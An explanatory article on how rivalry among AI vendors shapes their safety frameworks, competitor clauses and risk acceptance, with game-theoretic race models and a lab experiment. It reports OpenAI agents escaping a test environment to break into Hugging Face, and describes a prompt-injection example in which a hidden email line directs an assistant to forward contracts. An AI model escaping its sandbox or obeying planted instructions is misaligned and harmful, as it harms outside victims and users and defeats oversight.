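# How competition among AI vendors shapes safety commitments and the acceptance of security risks

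## AI vendors, their safety commitments and their security risks

AI vendors are companies that develop artificial intelligence models or sell products and platforms built on them. The largest publish policies on how they will handle dangerous models, and all of them decide for each release which security weaknesses to fix and which to accept. They consider their rivals when making both kinds of decision. Competition may lead a vendor to cut a safety test short for fear of losing customers, but it can also lead a vendor to spend more on preventing break-ins if its customers worry about them.

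### The vendors and what they compete for

At the end of 2026, three American companies lead the market for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Meta develops models including the downloadable Llama series, SpaceX owns xAI, which develops Grok, and Microsoft sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). They compete largely with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

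Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on corporate AI spending, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies pay for API access to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the figures were 40%, 27% and 21%. These estimates call for some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and its survey was small. It reached only about 400 decision-makers, all at US companies, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese newspaper's account of the report. Open models processed 19% of the text in the survey but accounted for only 4% of spending, since they cost about a fifth as much to use. 岳 reports that Chinese models accounted for 89% of US companies' spending on open models.

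AI vendors compete for investment as well as customers. When Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the race to the stock market as a race for the chips, data centers and talent that the money raised would buy. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX at that point but added that the lead "could be fleeting." Sales were growing at a pace with few precedents. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue in August at an annual rate of more than $40 billion, triple that of a year before, and cited reports that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

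Anthropic then had a weaker quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown partly on models that users disliked and partly on a strong release from OpenAI. He also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Commitments that large give the company strong reasons to care about a rival's next model.

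The leaders are also close in ability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it scored a record 174, with Astra by then at 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but found it poor at software engineering, the largest market for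 AI applications.

Open-weight developers have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The general gap is 8 index points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of its rules have an if-then form. A hypothetical rule is that if a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a known dangerous virus, then filters that block such requests must be in place before customers can use it. The condition in this rule is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers a duty. The filters are a safeguard, a measure that lowers the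 chance or severity of harm.

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the GovAI research blog. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds in each area. Models rated "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" must have them during development. It also contains a competitor clause, a provision that makes a duty depend on what rival developers do.

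Applying such a rule requires someone to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. On the first question, OpenAI treats test scores as indications and then weighs all the evidence together. For example, in its August 2026 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said that after a few days of internal tests it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical hacking ability. Under the April 2025 text, a Critical rating in that area requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it largely controls how long any such halt lasts.

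### Who can enforce a promise

Companies make safety promises in several forms, and the forms differ a great deal in what happens when a company breaks one.

Statements by executives are the least binding kind of commitment. If a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company would delay an unsafe model, usually nobody has a right to enforce that statement, and the main penalty for going back on it is embarrassment. Statements to investors are an exception, because securities law allows regulators and shareholders to take legal action against a company that misleads investors. This is one reason share filings contain such blunt warnings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

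A published framework is more exact, and outsiders can compare it line by line with what the company does, but the company can rewrite it. OpenAI calls its framework "a living document." An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews proposed changes and advises the company's leadership, which decides. Enforcement is also mostly internal. Employees can report violations, and the board can reverse a decision. A consumer-protection agency might treat a broken public promise as deception, though this is uncertain.

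Contracts give customers a remedy when a vendor breaks a commitment. A bank that buys an AI assistant can insist on a clause requiring the vendor to report any security breach within three days, and it can sue or leave if the vendor fails to report one. A third party harmed by the same product usually has no claim under that contract and must rely on general liability law.

Legal duties are the only safety commitments that a public authority can enforce on everyone's behalf. California's attorney general enforces the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Williams and Freund point out that these laws grew out of the companies' own frameworks. In California, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, but the developer writes the text. The attorney general can therefore challenge a company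 for breaking its framework much more easily than for writing one that demands too little.

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how it meets legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to publishing material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. A company with both kinds of policy that wants to match a less careful rival can loosen the voluntary one first, and may well do so legally.

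### Three kinds of security risk

The word "security" covers several different dangers in this industry, and they fall on different people.

The first danger is an attack on customers through the product they bought. The typical example is prompt injection, in which an AI system treats text it reads, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction. An attacker could email a lawyer a message with a hidden line telling an AI assistant with access to the mailbox to forward the last ten contracts. If the assistant does so, the lawyer and the clients bear the loss. Safety frameworks do little to cover such attacks, because ten stolen contracts fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, and the company handles lesser harms in other parts of its safety work. Decisions about these flaws are therefore mostly product decisions, which vendors make under the ordinary pressure to ship.

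Theft of model weights or trade secrets hurts the vendor. A thief who takes the weights has the vendor's product, can run it without the vendor's monitoring and can try to remove its refusals. Preventing theft therefore serves both the vendor's interests and public safety, although the vendor may consider only its lost sales and not the harm a thief could do to others. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and staff screening among its defenses.

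Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of that harm. Epoch researchers gave one of them, GLM 5.3, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model, on its own in an offline test, turned the fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome.

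The remaining danger comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. An agent under test may escape its test environment and act on someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victims may be neither customers nor investors, and may not have agreed to the risk. Such incidents can also happen before a model is released, when fewer of the written rules apply. OpenAI applies its legal framework to released models and only "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is that a model could circumvent oversight. Its security measures do include running models in closed environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

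### Residual risk and the ways to treat it

No safeguard removes a danger completely, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Risk managers recognize four standard responses to a risk: reduce it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it.

A family thinking of buying a house by a river can reduce the flood risk by building a barrier, or avoid it by buying a house on a hill instead. It can transfer part of the risk to an insurer, who will pay for flood damage but won't prevent it. Or it can accept the risk and move in knowing that a bad enough flood will come over the barrier. Most families by rivers combine these options, and some risk always remains for them to accept.

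An AI vendor whose assistant attackers might trick can train the model to resist, leave out the feature that reads email, write a contract that puts the losses on the customer, or ship the product as it stands. The last option is risk acceptance, a decision to go ahead with a known residual risk instead of removing it, avoiding it or passing it to someone else. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes this decision. A vendor that accepts a risk often does so on behalf of customers and strangers, while the revenue from an early release goes to the vendor.

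The level of acceptable risk remains vague. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels." It also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. Neither of its two frameworks sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. A number would be hard to defend because the estimates are so uncertain. But without one, a company can accept more risk as its rivals catch up while leaving its written policy unchanged.

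### How to tell whether competition was the cause

Changes in written policy are easier to see, but their causes are hard to establish. If a vendor drops a safeguard a month after a rival releases a better model, the release may be the reason. The vendor may also have dropped it because a new government opposes regulation, because new tests showed the safeguard did little, or because it cost too much. Several causes can also combine. Williams and Freund recount that when Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it cited both competitors' conduct and perverse incentives in its old rules.

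The reasons a company gives are weak evidence on their own, though they count for more when the company admits to an unflattering motive. A firm that wanted to cut costs anyway can blame its rivals, and a firm that did act out of fear of a rival may prefer to cite new research.

Internal documents are better evidence. An email in which a manager shortens a test because a competitor is about to launch comes close to proving that competition influenced that one decision. These documents become public mainly through lawsuits, official investigations and leaks, so they tend to come from firms already in trouble and may not reflect how other firms behave.

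People give too much weight to timing as evidence that competition caused a policy change. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new top model in November 2026, and when releases are this frequent, almost any policy change will come shortly after some rival's move. Timing is useful evidence when it is more specific, for instance when a company had set a date for a safety review and moved it only after a competitor announced a launch.

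Comparing firms can rule out some other explanations for weakened safeguards, because American vendors face much the same politics and can read the same published research. Competition is a more likely cause if the vendors losing ground weaken their safeguards while the leader keeps its own, and a less likely one if they all weaken their safeguards in the same month after a change in the law. But many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may copy a change Anthropic makes even if they have lost no customers. With only a dozen frameworks to compare, one or two unusual companies can also change the result.

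## Models of why a rival's progress makes a firm take more risk

A dozen safety frameworks are too few to establish how rivalry affects caution, so much of the argument rests on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game-theoretic models can show whether a firm that considers only its own payoff would have a reason to shorten a test because a competitor was close, and which market conditions strengthen or weaken that reason. They can't show that a particular vendor shortened a test for that reason.

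### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early paper that later work still cites, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

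A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. On the other side, the team would have won anyway one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now carries ε more risk. The gain and the cost balance at

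s = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure comes out above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster goes from 50% to 80%. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win on its merits, which means it has little to lose by dropping precautions.

When all the teams can see each other's capabilities, a rival's progress directly affects how much risk the leader takes. The most capable team still wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If its lead over the runner-up is Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. At e = 1, a leader 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster. If the runner-up closes the gap to 0.1, the leader's risk rises to 90%, even though the runner-up never overtakes it.

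More knowledge tends to raise the chance of disaster in this model. The table shows that chance when µ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams cut corners. If capability also matters much more than risk-taking, a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

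The finding about knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that the top score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a dangerous military technology and varies how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. In the model, states cut safety drastically when they discover they are close, but take less risk when they discover they are far apart. On balance, races were less risky when capabilities were public than when they were private, except where a small lead was nearly decisive. A small lead seems to matter less than that in the market for AI models, at least so far, since the second-placed vendor still has a large share of business sales.

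*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, a larger part goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, because some of the money goes to safety.

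### Two firms that can keep changing speed

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real vendors can speed up, watch what a competitor does and slow down again, which lets them reward or punish each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a race of this kind.

Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle at the time, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate (the hazard) that rises or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends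 both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(aA − bB), with a greater than b.

In one model, a firm's profit rises at rate a with its own progress and falls at rate b with its rival's. Because a is larger than b, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Two firms that are level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold could both race forever, or both pace, which here means advancing at speed g so that they stay on the threshold. With time measured in years and a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and g = 0.6, their profits grow at a − b = 0.2 a year if both race and at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 a year if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 0.08 a year to profit growth but exposes both firms to the hazard.

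Fudenberg and Koh sum up that exposure in one number, the effective hazard h. It is the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. If r is the rate at which the firms discount future profits, then, per unit of current annual profit,

joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)), and

joint racing is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + h).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 5.6 years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years if h is 0.05 and 4 years if h is 0.15.

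This comparison is only between joint futures, so it doesn't show whether a firm would keep pacing when it could speed up alone, or stop racing while its rival raced on. That depends on the equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − g)(a − b), the same 0.08 as in the joint comparison. The upper one is (1 − g)a = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

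| Effective hazard in the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Yes | No |
| From 0.08 to 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.20 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff matches the comparison between joint racing and joint pacing because a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by always racing. Such a firm is never behind, so it faces the same danger as under joint racing and earns at least as much, whatever the other firm does. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, no arrangement to pace forever can last.

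The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race no matter what. While still ahead, the leader can slow to speed g, which avoids the hazard for a time but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a. The rival's speed is the same either way, so b does not affect the cutoff. When the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival keeps racing, so not every firm races.

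Between the cutoffs, the firms have a coordination problem. Both would be better off if both paced, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case, with other parameter values, in which a slightly more capable firm slows until its rival catches up and the race then resumes. The leader's payoff is 0.3396, lower than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival had instead joined it in pacing after catching up, the slowdown would have been worthwhile. The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one ever stops pacing.

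The band is (1 − g)b wide, or 0.12 in the example, so it widens as a rival's progress does more harm. A larger b makes joint racing less rewarding for the pair but does not change the upper cutoff. In this model, fiercer competition mostly adds cases in which firms race even though both would rather not.

Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favor restraint in this model. But at a constant hazard of 0.05, the two firms in the example race even though the chance of disaster within ten years is about 39%. They accept that risk because they discount the future and count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about everyone else's losses. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up costs too much, and a leader following the pacing strategy races forever.

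### Progress that a rival cannot see

All of this assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. But vendors develop models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between development and release. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can then race unseen for time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other reacts.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with or without a lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because racing in secret is too dangerous for the firm doing it. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. In the earlier example, with a discount rate of 0.3 and a constant hazard, that maximum is about one year at a hazard of 0.10, two years at 0.12 and four years at 0.15. Real lags between internal use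 and release are mostly shorter than these limits, but the parameters are invented, and the limit falls to zero as the hazard nears 0.08.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track it. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing information, because teams in their model choose once and can use knowledge of a close rival only to cut their own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, so they can use it to catch a breach early.

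Visibility does not always help, even in repeated dealings. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that stop permanently, learn of each other's stops with a delay, and suspect that their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped has a reason to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

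Fudenberg and Koh quote a January 2026 exchange in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit the middle band, but a chief executive who had no intention of slowing down could give the same ones.

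### How much of the speed comes from the contest

The models so far give the direction of an effect but little information about its size, which Gan (2026) tries to estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

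A lab in this model has three reasons to hurry. Profits that come sooner are worth more. The lab bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds to the industry, since the danger falls on all three labs. A lab that arrives early also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan makes the contest for that prize fairly mild. A lab a full year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins it 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

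Gan compares racing with a common rule, a single research share that binds every lab and maximizes their joint payoff.

| | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
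| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |

The risk of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. The share of this gap due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab is first made to bear the full hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

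Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest's share is then 69% if one removes it first and 20% if one removes it last, an average of 44%. So even the claim that the contest is the larger cause depends on assuming a very high chance of catastrophe.

A deeper problem with these shares is that the contest's share is simply what the model's other factors leave over. Gan takes the eighteen months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are assumptions, as is the 50% research share. Gan then sets the sensitivity of the contest, meaning how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, so that three racing labs choose exactly 50%. At that speed, a month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, so a lab that still refuses the delay must gain as much by refusing. Earlier profits and the uncounted hazard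 account for 0.0075 of that gain. The rest, about nine-tenths, has to come from the contest because the model includes no other benefit.

Much of the weight on the contest is therefore a residual. If managers raced because they thought the danger was far below 75%, or because they needed revenue this year, the calculation would attribute the same residual to the prize. Gan acknowledges that the assumed speed largely determines how much the calculation attributes to the contest. The pace also depends heavily on the sensitivity. If the sensitivity were half as large, with everything else unchanged, the labs would put 8% of their computing into research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. Nobody has measured the sensitivity for real vendors. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of the sensitivity reproduces the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers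 with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those answers don't assume a takeoff at full speed, and assuming one should raise the estimates.

Comparing one firm's restraint with a common rule depends less on how causes are divided up. If one lab cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction when the rule binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In the University of Chicago account of their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals respond to small acts of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps regardless, and by speeding up if it is small. In Gan's model, each lab also picks one research share and holds it for the whole period, so none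 can slow down on condition that the others follow. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, and they can sustain pacing without an outside enforcer.

In Gan's model, openness can slow labs to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to slow down. If every lab publishes its capability research immediately, they all work from a single shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so being faster earns no prize. Each lab's research also moves everyone's frontier, so each lab weighs the whole hazard against its own gain. Real publication falls well short of this. A delay of a few months gives the publisher a head start, labs can keep part of their research private, and foreign competitors outside the arrangement can read what the others publish.

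Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab remains free to choose its speed and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk under racing would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would use part of the extra safety to go faster, putting 75% of their computing into research. A common rule with the same safety effort would bring the risk to 4%. Gan's conclusion covers speed and general safety effort, but the model leaves out a large part of what audits are for, which is finding specific flaws and getting companies to fix them.

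### An experiment with paid players

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them to play competing technology companies. After dropouts, timeouts and failed comprehension tests, the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

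In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

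Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They did so 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. That difference is statistically significant, though only just. (One figure caption in the paper gives its direction the other way round, but the averages and the regressions agree that the low-risk group was the less careful one.)

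The results behind the paper's title come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing the data. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high in the main regressions, depending on the specification. This is the paper's most robust finding, but it is weaker in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking. In that regression, the odds are about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance.

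The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker still, and too weak to support a firm claim. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect is significant in one of the main specifications (p = 0.048) but not in the closely related one that leaves out a player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the effect reverses, and players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe again.

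The design also limits what the experiment can show about competition. Every player had a rival and the same prize, so there was no comparison group without competition. Unsafe paid more in every single round whatever the opponent did. Only the winner risked a setback, whereas the disasters in the theoretical models hit everyone. Still, the results hint that people respond to a competitor's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when they would bear a large part of the loss.

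### Where the assumptions fit AI vendors

Some of the assumptions describe the industry quite well. The leading vendors are close in ability, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues this is when taking precautions is most likely to put the leader behind. A strong OpenAI release seems to have contributed to Anthropic's weaker quarter, which is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula. Vendors also hold unreleased models whose abilities their competitors can only guess at.

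Fudenberg and Koh's model has two players, but the market has more, and open-weight developers follow close behind the three American leaders. If two leaders slow down, a developer that hasn't slowed down can overtake them, and the two then give up profit but still face the danger.

The assumption that firms agree on the size of the danger is harder to defend. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm knows the hazard and knows that its rival does too, but real executives disagree widely about it. Suppose, in the worked example, that one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.05. The first firm would accept joint pacing. The second expects to earn more by racing, whatever its rival does, so the firms won't pace jointly unless it is persuaded otherwise. Evidence about how dangerous AI models are may therefore matter as much as any agreement between the vendors.

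The theoretical models can also get the timing of danger wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden progress, an AI model creates risk only once the firm deploys it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret takes on the risk before it earns the profit, which should make secret racing somewhat less tempting to a firm that recognizes the risk.

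The models fit AI vendors least well in the kind of harm they assume. Firms in these models hold back because a disaster would ruin them along with everyone else. Some losses of control might do that, but a prompt injection that empties one law firm's mailbox would hardly change the vendor's profits, and a competitor may even gain. With ordinary security flaws like this, the reward for shipping first remains, but the shared fear that supports pacing is missing. Restraint then has to come from customers who leave, courts that award damages, or rules that apply to all vendors, and none of the models described here includes these in the firms' payoffs.

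## Commitments that loosen when competitors do not match them

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep a slow pace because each slows down on condition that the other does too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written conditions about rivals into their safety frameworks, but these work in opposite directions. OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may lower them if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. Anthropic once had a similar arrangement, but since February 2026 it has started with a shorter list of duties, which it promises to extend if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are also careful.

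### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI's clause stands in the Preparedness Framework under the heading "Marginal risk," which means the risk that one company's model adds to the risk already in the world. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability in an area that OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

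- It has "rigorously" confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm."
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The risk areas are separate, so a rival's unguarded biology model would not justify weaker protection against hacking. A rival's release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires, but not the rating of OpenAI's own model. OpenAI rates biological ability by how much a model helps a novice who already has the tools available in 2021, so a model stays High even if competitors sell equivalent ones.

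OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself, and no outsider has to agree that the rival's safeguards are worse or that the added risk is small. The clause sets no deadline for the announcement and no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival later fixes its model. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, describes the trigger more narrowly. It requires a rival to release a high-risk system, while the framework also covers a rival that only develops one. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI would find it hard to rigorously confirm anything about a model that a competitor has not released.

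Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, one factor it weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments," meaning competitors' models that have crossed the same thresholds and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal this factor. But only the clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, so a company that wanted to give some weight to a careless competitor would find it easier to do so through the ordinary review.

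Any use of the clause should be visible, because OpenAI has to announce it. In the most demanding case so far, OpenAI called for stronger safeguards rather than looser ones. It did so in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, which rated Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability. The statement still linked to the April 2025 framework, in which OpenAI had written that it expected to update the text before any model reached a Critical level.

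Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A rival that skips such monitoring can spend that computing power on research or customers, and competitor clauses exist to limit this disadvantage. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. The finished revision may change or drop the competitor clause.

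### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In version 2.2 (2025), it still presented the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The promise sounded absolute, and many readers took it to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

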